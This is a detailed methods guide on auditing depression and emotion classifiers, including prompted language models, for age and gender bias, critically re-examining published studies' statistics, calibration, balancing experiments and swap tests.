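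Their toolbox also reduces the number of tests by comparing each cell with people who differ from it on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This helps an auditor find a cell with poor results but not explain them, because the two groups differ in both age and gender. To look for a cause, the auditor should compare the young women with young men and, separately, with older women.

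Lists of significant gaps are also biased towards large groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, divided synthetic patients into groups in 15 ways, including by age and sex. The number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the team divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. A large gap among older men may therefore be missing from such a list because the dataset has too few older men.

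*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved, and reporting its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. In its simulations, a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. Merging small groups gives a more precise estimate, but only for the combined group.

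A regression can instead estimate each cell's result partly from patterns across the other cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found this more accurate than analysing each cell alone, even for groups with fewer than 25 people. The estimate for older men then relies partly on results for younger men and older women. If the classifier performs poorly only on older men, the regression may understate the problem.

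### Whether a score means the same in each group

Some services use the classifier's score, not just its yes-or-no flag. The score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, every score equals the share of people with that score who have the condition. For example, 30% of women who score 0.30 have the condition, and so do 30% of men who score 0.30. To check this, an auditor sorts each group's scores into ranges and compares the average score in each range with the share of people in that range who have the condition.

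Researchers often summarise these comparisons with the expected calibration error, which averages the differences. Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing it between groups of different sizes, because chance alone makes it larger in small ones. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and 30% of the people in a range have the condition. The observed share will differ from 30% by an average of 1.6 percentage points with 500 people in the range, and by about 8 with 20 people. The score would therefore appear badly calibrated for a small group of older users even if it were as well calibrated for them as for everyone else.

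Matched datasets create a calibration problem. If half of each gender in the training data is depressed, the scores are calibrated to a base rate of 50% for everyone. To convert a score s to a probability for the population, an auditor expresses it as odds, s / (1 − s), then multiplies by the population's odds of depression, b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate for the person's gender. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4. If the base rate is 16% for women and 10% for men, that score means a 43% chance of depression for a woman and 31% for a man. The conversion is valid only if each group, depressed and healthy, writes the same way in the dataset as in the population.

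Calibration is easy to overlook in text classification. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of anxiety in children's medical notes, compared error rates between groups but left calibration to future work.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When base rates differ between women and men, a classifier generally cannot both give scores that mean the same for each group and make errors equally often in each.

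Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for average scores. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the base rate b. Let x be the average score of the people with the condition and y that of the people without it. Then

b = bx + (1 − b)y, so y = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same for women and men but b is not, the equation can hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the classifier predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

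Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, while studying predictions of reoffending. It concerns precision, which is what calibration means when there are only two possible scores:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × t

In the worked example, 43% of the women the classifier flags are depressed. If it had the same true positive rate (0.80) and false positive rate (0.20) for men, only 31% of the men it flags would be depressed. To raise that to 43% with the same true positive rate, the false positive rate for men would have to be 0.117.

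This result changes how to interpret the 8.3 points that the split assigned to errors. Suppose the evidence of depression in people's writing follows one bell curve among the ill and another among the healthy, with the same distance between the curves for women and men. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated and the service flags anyone with at least a 16% chance of depression. If the women's rates are 0.80 and 0.20, the men's will be 0.70 and 0.12, as in the example. The classifier can therefore distinguish ill people from healthy ones equally well in both groups and still produce this error gap, because the base rates differ.

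*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the effect with a larger difference. Its two simulated groups have illness base rates of 50% and 30%, and the score is calibrated in both. At a threshold of 0.50, the group with more illness has a higher false positive rate (26.7% versus 9.3%) and a lower false negative rate (28.2% versus 52.6%).

An auditor who finds this pattern should compare the AUCs and calibration before attributing the error gap to flawed data. If the AUCs are similar and calibration is good in both groups, the base rates probably explain much of the gap. If the group with the higher base rate instead has more missed cases, or if one group's AUC is clearly lower, the classifier probably detects emotional states less well in one group or was trained on worse labels for it.

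A calibrated classifier can still miss depressed people. A program that gave every American aged 60 or over a score of 0.087 would be perfectly calibrated for that age group as a whole, but with any threshold above 0.087 it would find none of the depressed people in it. Less extreme versions can occur in practice. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores, so a service that selects the highest scores will probably select too few of their members. If older people reveal less of their distress in writing, a calibrated classifier may select too few of them.

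Calibration also depends on the labels. Chouldechova cautions that many offenders go unidentified, so an audit based on recorded reoffending can mislead if police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others. Undiagnosed depression creates the same problem. With the faulty label described above, a score perfectly calibrated against the labels in both groups would still overstate the women's true risk of 12% by seven percentage points and the men's by less than three.

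## Changing the training data to test an explanation

Measuring a finished classifier shows the size of a gap, but several explanations usually fit the same figures. A developer can test some of them by changing the training data, retraining the classifier and checking whether the results change as each explanation predicts.

| Test | Explanation under test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
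| Train a model on age and gender alone | The text classifier mostly recognises who is young or female | The model does little better than guessing |
| Equalise the group-by-label table | The classifier learned from the counts that women are more often depressed | The gap stays the same |
| Vary the size and mix of the dataset | The training data has too few people from one group | Adding people from that group does not narrow the gap |
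| Train on one group and test on both | The classifier learned how the other group writes | Models trained on either group do worse on the same group |

If the gap shrinks, the result is harder to interpret, because most of these changes also reduce the amount of training data. A classifier trained on less data usually performs worse, and its performance may drop more for one group than for another.

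### A baseline that sees only age and gender

The easiest test is to compare the full text classifier with the age-and-gender model from the dataset audit. If they perform about equally well, the text classifier may be relying on little more than cues to a person's age and gender.

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses*, made this comparison using 483 Twitter users who had disclosed a diagnosis of depression, 370 who had disclosed one of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 1,104 randomly chosen controls. The table gives the AUC of logistic regressions trained on different features.

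| Features | Depression or control | PTSD or control | Depression or PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.559 | 0.513 | 0.522 |
| Age | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| Age and gender | 0.590 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| 12,677 words and short phrases | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.812 |

Age and gender predict depression only slightly better than guessing. The score for gender, 0.559, is also close to the 0.57 that the national difference in depression rates would produce in a random sample. A link between demographics and labels therefore cannot account for most of the text classifier's score of 0.859.

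Adding thousands of words and phrases to a classifier that uses only age barely improves its ability to tell depression from PTSD. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found few words that still separated the two conditions once they controlled for age, and they warn that a classifier like this would probably predict PTSD too often in older people. Part of the age pattern is real, since the surveys they cite show PTSD becoming more common until people's fifties. But the rate then drops from 9.2% to 2.5% after 60. A logistic regression with age as its only feature can't follow that rise and fall, because its scores can only move in one direction as age increases. It would therefore give its highest PTSD scores to the oldest users.

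A weakness of this baseline is that software estimated the ages and genders from the same tweets. If depression makes people write like younger people, their estimated age partly reflects a symptom, and the baseline overstates how well demographics alone predict depression. Ordinary errors in the estimates make it understate this. Ages from a registration form or questionnaire would avoid both problems.

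Matching the controls should make the baseline fail. Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015) did this for CLPsych, a dataset they built for a competition and describe in *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*. They deleted the tweet in which each user had disclosed a diagnosis but kept up to 3,000 others, some of which still mention the illness. They then matched each user with a control of the same estimated gender and the closest estimated age, drawn from people who had tweeted during two weeks in early 2013. The training portion has 327 users with depression and 246 with PTSD, and the test portion has 150 with each condition. Every user in both portions has a matched control.

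The competition also asked teams to tell depression from PTSD. The matching pairs each ill user with a control but doesn't make the two ill groups similar in age, so a system could do well on this task by estimating age alone.

A related check is to remove demographic effects from the features instead of testing demographics separately. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, the AUC of a speech model fell from 0.63 to 0.59 after the researchers removed the influence of age and education. The validation group had only 39 people, so a change of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

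### Breaking the link between gender and label

If a classifier has learned from its training data that women are more often depressed, removing that pattern from the data should make it flag fewer women and more men. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, tested this on DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews in which participants talk for 7 to 35 minutes to Ellie, a virtual interviewer that a researcher controls from another room. Much research depends on this dataset. Of the ten depression-screening studies in a table in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, five used DAIC-WOZ or its extended version.

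DAIC-WOZ has 107 interviews for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. In the training portion, 17 of 44 women (39%) and 14 of 63 men (22%) are depressed, which gives a log odds ratio of 0.79. A classifier using only gender would reach an AUC of 0.60 on these interviews. The training and validation portions together contain 43 depressed people, one more than Junias and colleagues counted in 186 interviews. They therefore seem to have left out the depressed people in the test portion, and the dataset's true base rates are probably higher than their figures.

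Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt an existing model, DepAudioNet. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, a chart of a voice's energy at each frequency over time. They suspected that this format emphasises pitch, a proxy for gender, so they also built models that take the raw sound wave. Yang and colleagues later found some support for this in the same 107 interviews. Of the 20 voice features that best separated depressed from healthy speakers, 11 also differed significantly between women and men, and four of the top five were measures of pitch.

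To break the link, Bailey and Plumbley cut every combination of gender and label to the size of the smallest group, the 14 depressed men. They trained six versions of the models on the data before and after balancing and calculated F1 twice for each gender, once with "depressed" as the positive class and once with "not depressed". The table shows one version of each type and counts the changes across all six.

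| F1 | DepAudioNet, before and after | Raw audio, before and after | All six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, depressed | 0.619, 0.397 | 0.547, 0.418 | Fell in six |
| Women, not depressed | 0.637, 0.696 | 0.505, 0.808 | Rose in five |
| Men, depressed | 0.279, 0.264 | 0.471, 0.555 | Rose in five |
| Men, not depressed | 0.800, 0.730 | 0.846, 0.766 | Fell in six |
| Average for everyone | 0.627, 0.539 | 0.619, 0.641 | Fell in four |

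#### Whether lost training data explains the change

Balancing reduced the training data from 107 interviews to 56, but DepAudioNet had been using only about 62 of the 107, because it already discarded healthy interviews until it had as many healthy as depressed ones. Those 62 would have included, on average, 11 healthy women and 20 healthy men. Balancing therefore removed three depressed women and about six healthy men, and added about three healthy women.

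When six of the 62 interviews were removed, the scores moved in opposite directions, much as one would expect if the models had begun to flag fewer women and more men. Losing data should only have made the models slightly worse at everything, so this pattern is the best evidence in the study that they had learned the link between gender and depression.

The fall in average F1 is less convincing evidence. Bailey and Plumbley take it to mean that the uneven training data had made DepAudioNet look better than it was. For that to happen, the gender shortcut must also raise scores in the validation portion, but gender and depression are only weakly linked there. Seven of the 19 women and five of the 16 men are depressed. Flagging every woman and no man would give an average F1 of 0.51, compared with about 0.48 for flagging the same number of people at random. The shortcut alone therefore adds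 about 0.03, while DepAudioNet lost 0.09.

A loss of 0.09 amounts to about three more mistakes among 35 people. All six comparisons used the same 35 people, and Bailey and Plumbley had also used them to choose training settings, so the comparisons are not independent evidence. Bailey and Plumbley's conclusion that raw audio is more robust to gender bias depends on similarly small differences. A stronger experiment would compare many balanced sets of 56 interviews with many random sets of 56 that keep the original link, and test both on more people.

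Later work suggests that a model can stop using gender without losing accuracy. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) also found a higher F1 for depression in women than in men. When the researchers trained three speech models to suppress information about gender, the average F1 of the two genders rose in all three.

### Balancing by age as well as gender

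The closest recent repetition, *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025), uses text and includes age. People with major depressive disorder in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam recorded themselves describing something they were looking forward to in the coming week. Software transcribed their answers, which averaged about 30 words. The team used seven language models to predict from the transcripts whether each speaker had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and compared results without demographic balancing to results from datasets balanced by age, by gender or by both.

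The group-by-label counts can be used to predict the effect of balancing. Speakers with severe symptoms were on average six years younger than the others in English and eight years younger in Dutch, while gender had almost no relation to severity in either language. In Spanish, severity was related to gender but hardly to age. If the models had been relying on age, balancing by age should therefore lower the scores in English and Dutch. Balancing by gender should affect the scores only in Spanish.

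The next table shows balanced accuracy. The first two columns estimate the accuracy possible from the speaker's age or gender alone, and the age figures assume that ages are normally distributed. The other columns average the published scores of the seven models.

| Language | Age alone | Gender alone | Models, no demographic balancing | Balanced by age | Balanced by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
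| English | 58% | 50% | 62% | 65% | 55% |
| Spanish | 52% | 58% | 68% | 51% | 60% |
| Dutch | 60% | 50% | 61% | 58% | 62% |

Without demographic balancing, the Dutch models did barely better than a prediction from age alone. This leaves little evidence that they detected depression, though it does not prove that they relied on age.

The effects of balancing mostly contradict the predictions. Balancing by age lowered scores most in Spanish, where age was almost unrelated to severity, and the English average rose. Balancing by gender lowered the English average by seven points, although gender was not linked to severity. Something other than the removal of a demographic shortcut must have changed the English scores.

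The most likely causes are chance and a loss of data. Perez-Toro and colleagues state that they used 208 samples in every condition, but the published scores seem inconsistent with that. Without demographic balancing, six of the seven English scores are exact multiples of 1/266, which suggests a test set of 266 recordings. After balancing by age, six of the seven are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32. If the training sets differed in the same way, the comparison can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having much less training data. With 32 test recordings, a change in the result for one recording shifts the score by about three percentage points.

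Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that age affects performance more than gender does, but their significance tests give this little support. Balancing by age alone made a significant difference for one of the seven models, balancing by gender alone for none, and balancing by both for six. Balancing by both also leaves the fewest recordings to choose from.

### Varying the size and mix of the dataset

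A classifier may also do badly on a group because its training data includes too few of that group's members. Aguirre and colleagues tested this explanation on CLPsych and on MULTITASK, a larger Twitter dataset with 1,400 depressed users and 1,400 controls. MULTITASK combines part of CLPsych with other collections assembled in the same way, and includes each user's full public history. The team kept only the CLPsych users who had at least 100 tweets, which left 475 depressed users and their controls.

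The team divided users by gender and by race, both estimated by software. It had so few Black, Asian and Hispanic users that it combined them into one category, people of colour.

| F1 | CLPsych | MULTITASK | MULTITASK, equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

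Comparing all women with all men would hide most of the differences in F1, because white users dominate both datasets and their F1 differs by only 0.01 to 0.03 between genders. The large gaps appear only when users are grouped by both race and gender. The classifier did worst on women of colour in CLPsych but on men of colour in MULTITASK. If one group's depression were harder to detect in writing, the classifier should do badly on that group in both datasets.

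#### What equal group sizes changed

In MULTITASK, equal group sizes reduced the largest gap in F1 from 0.46 to 0.34, mostly because F1 fell by 0.09 for women of colour. It rose by only 0.03 for men of colour. Equalising the four groups also shrinks the dataset, because each group is cut to the size of the smallest. Matching the mix to US depression rates lowered F1 less for the other groups and raised it to between 0.54 and 0.56 for men of colour. The study does not compare the balanced datasets with random samples of the same size, which would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of having less data.

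A second experiment, on CLPsych, did control for group size. Aguirre and colleagues took equal numbers of users from each group, increased the numbers step by step and trained 25 classifiers at each step. At equal numbers, the classifiers still performed worse for people of colour than for white users, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation. Results for the smaller groups also kept improving after the team had included everyone in those groups and was adding only people from other groups. Some signs of depression therefore carry over between groups, which is an argument against discarding data to balance them.

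#### Why the F1 figures may exaggerate the gap

F1 rises with a group's base rate. The classifier from the earlier example has an F1 of 0.44 at a base rate of 10%, but would have an F1 of 0.88 at 90%. The datasets have equal numbers of depressed users and controls overall, but the two groups were originally matched without regard to race, so the split may be very uneven among men or women of colour. Differences in base rates alone could then produce gaps almost as large as the published ones.

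The results for men of colour are also less stable than they look from the published intervals. The interval of ±0.016 around their F1 of 0.45 appears to describe the average of 100 training runs. If so, the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.01 for white women. With equal group sizes, F1 rose to 0.48 but the interval widened to ±0.030, so the rise could be due to chance.

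Error rates are less sensitive to the split between depressed users and controls, and Aguirre and colleagues report two measures based on them. They describe the first, equal opportunity, as equalising false positive rates. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), whom they cite for the term, define it by true positive rates, so that people who have the condition are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group. Yang and colleagues use this definition too. The second measure, equalised odds, requires both true and false positive rates to be equal across groups. In MULTITASK, the equal opportunity difference fell from 0.18 to 0.12 with equal group sizes, but Aguirre and colleagues' description leaves it unclear whether the groups became more alike in missed cases or in false alarms.

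#### Pop fans and misclassified users

In a follow-up study, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) looked for the content behind these errors. They used software to sort the tweets' words into topics. For each topic, they calculated how much of its use in a group came from people the classifier had misclassified.

Several of the topics most closely tied to errors were about pop stars. Among men of colour in MULTITASK, misclassified people accounted for 95% of the use of a topic about the boy band One Direction, compared with only 9% among white women. In CLPsych, the figure for a similar topic was highest among women of colour, at 84%. In both datasets, the group with the highest figure also had the lowest F1. Only 110 people appear in both datasets, so shared users are unlikely to explain why the pattern recurs.

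The classifier may have learned to treat writing about a boy band as a sign of depression because many depressed users in the training data were fans. If so, the topic is a proxy for a certain kind of young user in a certain year, and the classifier will make errors on other people who share the interest. However, in a group this small, a few prolific fans could produce a figure of 95%. Retraining without the fan topics would show how much of the gap depends on them.

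Aguirre and Dredze also found a topic that may reflect a real difference in expression. Words such as "fat", "weight" and "skinny" were much more common among depressed women than among female controls, but not among depressed white men compared with male controls. Neither study analysed age, although fan topics probably vary with it.

### Training on one gender and testing on both

If a classifier does worse on women because it learned mainly from men, a model trained only on women should do better on women than on men. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*. They used Reddit users who had marked themselves as male or female when posting in r/AskMen or r/AskWomen in 2019, so they did not need software to guess gender. They counted anyone who had posted in r/depression that year as depressed.

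An initial sample with realistic proportions had only 26 depressed people in its test sets, so the team built larger samples with similar numbers of depressed users and controls. These contained 721 depressed men and 820 male controls, and 613 depressed women and 712 female controls. About 47% of the men and 46% of the women were depressed, so base rates cannot explain a difference in scores. The team removed all posts in r/depression, trained one logistic regression on 80% of the men and another on 80% of the women, and tested both models on the remaining men and the remaining women.

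| Model | Score on men | Score on women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men | 0.770 | 0.702 |
| Trained on women | 0.758 | 0.707 |

Both models did better on men than on women. Training on the same gender as the test users improved performance by only 0.012 for men and 0.005 for women, while the gap between men and women was at least ten times the improvement for women. These results count against the idea that a model does worse on women merely because it was trained on men.

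#### Whether the test sets are large enough

Sherman and colleagues do not name the measure in their text. Plain accuracy does not fit, because the test sets had about 308 men and 265 women, and no whole number of correct answers gives 0.758 out of 308 or 0.707 out of 265. The scores could be AUC or F1 values.

If the gaps are differences in AUC, the 95% confidence interval for the larger one, 0.068, runs from about −0.01 to 0.15. The smaller gap, 0.051, is even less certain. Neither establishes that depression is easier to detect in men, and they do not confirm each other because both come from the same test users. Five-fold cross-validation would have given a more precise estimate from the same data by testing on all 1,541 men and 1,325 women, a different fifth in each round. If the gap had remained 0.068, its interval would have run from about 0.03 to 0.11.

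Even a confirmed gap could come from errors in the labels. Some people post in r/depression to ask for help with a partner or relative, as Sherman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a quarter of the women labelled "depressed" had done this and otherwise wrote like the controls, while none of the men had. An AUC of 0.77 for women would fall to about 0.70, whichever gender the model was trained on. Reading a sample of the r/depression posts by women and men would show whether this happened.

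#### Words that point in opposite directions

The two models shared 50,967 features, some of which had opposite effects. "Gay" and "gay men" lowered the depression score in the model trained on men and raised it in the one trained on women. "My mum" raised the score in the men's model and lowered it in the women's, while "my son" did the reverse. "Trump" was a strong sign of depression in the women's model and neutral in the men's.

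Sherman and colleagues offer explanations for these differences, such as closer bonds between parents and children of the same gender. But each model was trained on little more than a thousand people, so many of the 50,000 features will differ in sign between models by chance. A simple check would be to split the men at random into two halves, train a model on each and count the words with opposite effects. The differences between men and women would be evidence that the genders use these words differently only if their count were clearly higher than the count between the two halves.

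#### Other comparisons of separate and joint training

Other studies do not settle which gender is harder to classify. Smirnov and colleagues found higher error rates for men across 414 combinations of model and emotion category. They compared existing mood classifiers instead of training new ones on each gender, so their result does not directly contradict the Reddit study. But it shows that a finding about depression labels on one platform cannot be generalised to all emotional-state classifiers.

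Results are also mixed on whether to train separate models for women and men. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection*, a 2024 review, describes some studies in which single-gender models outperformed joint models and others in which joint models did better on each gender. Separate models have less data to learn from, as in the anorexia study, where joint training gave better results for women. They can also preserve a difference in base rates. Separate models for the women and men in DAIC-WOZ would still tend to flag women more readily, even if a woman and a man described their symptoms identically.

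### Training on younger people and testing on older ones

For age, the best evidence of this kind comes from transcripts of speech. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) trained a language model on thousands of people aged 18 to 65 (average age 30), then tested it on new people from the same population and on 161 patients from a retirement community. Both groups talked to an app about subjects such as their home life and then answered the PHQ-8. The AUC was 0.828 for the general population and 0.761 for the retirement community.

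The two groups differ in session length as well as age. Sessions from the retirement community averaged about 450 words instead of 800. The results by age band help to separate the two effects.

| Age | General population | Retirement community |
|---|---|---|
| 46–65 | 0.813 (288 sessions) | 0.782 (289 sessions) |
| Over 65 | 0.733 (23 sessions) | 0.688 (328 sessions) |

Among people aged 46 to 65, the AUC was only 0.03 lower in the retirement community than in the general population. Within that community, it was 0.09 lower for people over 65 than for those aged 46 to 65. Most of the decline is therefore associated with age rather than with the community, and the 23 sessions from people over 65 in the general population are consistent with this. Most of the 161 patients took part several times, so the figures are less precise than they would be if each session came from a different patient.

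The researchers describe the model as portable across ages, partly because the AUC was 0.82 for older patients whose PHQ-8 result was always above or always below the cut-off. For the 42 patients whose result changed between sessions, the AUC was 0.61. But leaving out people near the cut-off makes the task easier at any age. The younger test group included such people, and because each younger person contributed only one session, nobody could identify and remove them. A fair comparison includes everyone in both groups, and the gap remains when they are all included.

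This design cannot show why the model does worse on people over 65. Their speech may contain fewer signs of depression, the transcription software may make more mistakes with older voices, or the model may have learned from too few people of that age. Training a second model on older people and testing it on both groups would help separate the last explanation from the other two. Sikström, Kelmendi and Persson trained on each age group, but their older group began at 33. The retirement community had only 39 patients who always scored as depressed, too few to train a comparable model.

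## Auditing a general language model used as the classifier

A developer can build a classifier without collecting training data by asking a large language model such as GPT-4o-mini whether the writer of a message seems depressed. The company that trained the model used an enormous amount of text, which it does not publish and most of which has no label for anyone's mental state. An auditor therefore can't make a group-by-label table of the training data, and usually can't retrain the model on balanced data either.

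An auditor has to judge the model by its answers. The prompt, meaning the instructions sent with each message, is part of the classifier because rewording it can change the error rates. In a swap test, the auditor changes only the stated age or gender in a text and checks whether the output changes. In a subgroup test, the auditor runs the model on texts by real people and uses trusted labels to compare its error rates between groups.

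### Running a swap test

An auditor can start with a message such as "I'm a 24-year-old man. I haven't slept properly for three weeks and I feel nothing." The auditor makes a copy in which the writer is a woman, sends the two versions to the model in separate conversations, and does the same with several hundred other messages. The auditor also has to change names and pronouns to match the stated gender, and leave out messages in which the swap would alter the facts, such as those that mention pregnancy. Age is harder to swap, because a message about school exams makes little sense from a 70-year-old.

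Carelessly swapping demographic details in a prompt can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to bias. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a short description of a patient's age, race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from the answer to the original question. But the program inserted an age of 45 whenever the question did not open with an age, even before a case about a newborn. Adding any sentence can also change an answer. Comparing the answers for a White man with those for a White woman would have isolated the effect of sex.

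A larger study from emergency medicine has a better design. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) created 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and asked five models how urgently each patient needed care. GPT-4.1-Nano changed its answer in 9.9% of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super in 43.8%. Some changes are random, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Young and Matthews repeated identical cases to measure this random variation, which was 0.4%, far below the 11.7% of gender-swapped pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer.

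Random variation can be much larger than that. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four models to answer the PHQ-8 as imaginary patients. Two runs of the same prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but it rated the woman as less urgent than the man about as often as the reverse. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. Yet women and men with the same DeepSeek urgency rating were admitted to hospital at nearly the same rate, so a calibration check would have missed the problem.

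For a distress classifier, suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Man's version flagged | Man's version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version flagged | 270 | 60 |
| Woman's version not flagged | 30 | 640 |

Only the 90 pairs with different answers carry information about bias. McNemar's test compares the two directions:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.0

The test value is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the model flags women more readily than men. Comparing the totals, 330 flagged women and 300 flagged men, as if they came from unrelated texts gives a value of only 2.1 and fails to detect the difference.

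Depression is more common among women, so an accurate score for the same text can be higher for a woman, and a changed answer is not always a mistake. Requiring identical scores rules out this difference, as does matching the training data. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand whether the model may use gender. If it may, the test should check whether the shift is larger than the base rates justify.

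### Why a model can pass and still treat groups differently

The easiest way to pass a swap test is to delete the information the test changes. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from each case, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 0.5% of pairs, about the level of random variation. But removing "I'm a man" from a message doesn't change the rest of the man's writing, including his topics, his pronouns and how directly he describes his feelings.

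Suppose 60% of depressed women and 40% of depressed men name their feelings openly, and a model that ignores stated gender detects 90% of the people who do and 50% of those who don't. Its true positive rate is 74% for women (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) and 66% for men. The model would still pass a swap test, because changing "man" to "woman" in a message does not change how openly it names feelings.

A subgroup test can detect this gap. The auditor collects texts from people who have reported their age and gender, and obtains labels from a clinical interview, a questionnaire or the writers themselves. The model then scores the texts with the same prompt and settings that the service will use, and the auditor compares true and false positive rates between groups. The test needs as many people as an audit of any other classifier.

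Smirnov and colleagues ran such a test on nine open-weight language models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The prompt contained only a TalkLife post and a request to classify it as positive, neutral or negative. All nine models made more errors on men's posts than on women's, both by choosing the opposite sentiment and by calling an emotional post neutral. A swap test cannot be used on most such prompts because they do not state the writer's gender.

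The gap also depends on the emotion. Across all the methods that Smirnov and colleagues tested, including older classifiers and word lists, the gap was small for posts that their writers had tagged "annoyed" and large for those tagged "lonely". If women and men posted about loneliness equally often, the methods would on average detect it about 16% more often in women's posts.

The language models were added late and were not in the study's pre-registered plan. The team ran every model on its own computers to protect users' privacy, so the results do not cover large commercial models. The models were not given the writers' gender. Telling a model that the writer is a man might lead it to make more errors or fewer, so the missing information does not justify Smirnov and colleagues' description of the gap as a lower bound.

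Conversely, a model might respond strongly to stated gender in a swap test but have similar error rates for real women and men, because few of them state their gender. An audit therefore needs both a swap test and a comparison of error rates.

### GPT-4o-mini on interview transcripts

Junias and colleagues ran a subgroup test on DAIC-WOZ, the interviews that Bailey and Plumbley had used. They gave GPT-4o-mini each transcript with one, three or five labelled examples, and repeated every setting 20 times with different examples. For comparison, they trained Mental-RoBERTa on the same interviews. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with one example and for Mental-RoBERTa before any correction for bias. The last column, the false positive rate, is calculated from the other two as 1 plus the true positive rate minus twice the balanced accuracy.

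| | True positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa, women | 0.53 | 0.725 | 0.08 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, men | 0.39 | 0.666 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, women | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, men | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o-mini had higher balanced accuracy than Mental-RoBERTa for both genders, by about 0.07 for women but only 0.02 for men. It found many more of the depressed men, but it also wrongly flagged about seven times as many healthy men.

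Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini has less gender bias than Mental-RoBERTa because it scores 0.93 rather than 0.86 on a measure they call equalised odds. They calculate this measure as 1 minus the difference in true positive rates between genders. Equalised odds normally requires equal false positive rates as well, and including them removes most of GPT-4o-mini's advantage. Its largest gap is 13 percentage points, in false positives, compared with 14 points, in true positives, for Mental-RoBERTa.

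Comparing only the predicted rates of depression for women and men would hide the problem. The published precision, 67% for women and 38% for men, fits a sample in which about 37% of the women and 23% of the men are depressed. These rates are higher than the 27% and 19% in the study's own counts, but close to those in the training portion of DAIC-WOZ. At the higher rates, GPT-4o-mini would flag about 44% of the women and 45% of the men, although a much larger share of the women are depressed.

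The published p-values overstate the evidence for a general gap. Junias and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference in balanced accuracy, but their tests treat the 20 repetitions as separate observations, even though the repetitions used different examples to assess largely the same people. The result therefore shows that the gap does not depend on the choice of examples, but it is weak evidence that new participants would show the same gap. With 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, the gap of 0.10 has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.25.

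#### Telling the model to be fair

The team also tried two longer prompts. One listed signs of depression in language, such as frequent use of "I" and negative emotion words. The other used the same list but added an instruction to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics. Comparing these two prompts isolates the effect of the fairness instruction. The table gives the gaps between women and men in percentage points. The false positive gaps come from rounded figures and could be off by two or three points.

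| Labelled examples | True positive gap, without and with the instruction | False positive gap, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5, 3 | 11, 11 |
| Three | 2, 0 | 12, 16 |
| Five | 5, 1 | 7, 9 |

The instruction slightly narrowed the gap in missed cases each time, but not the gap in false alarms. Junias and colleagues describe the true positive gap with one example as significant until they added the fairness instruction, but their table gives p-values of 0.070 for the shortest prompt and 0.088 for the list of signs, neither significant at the usual 5% level. In a group of about 20 depressed people, a change of two percentage points amounts to less than half a person.

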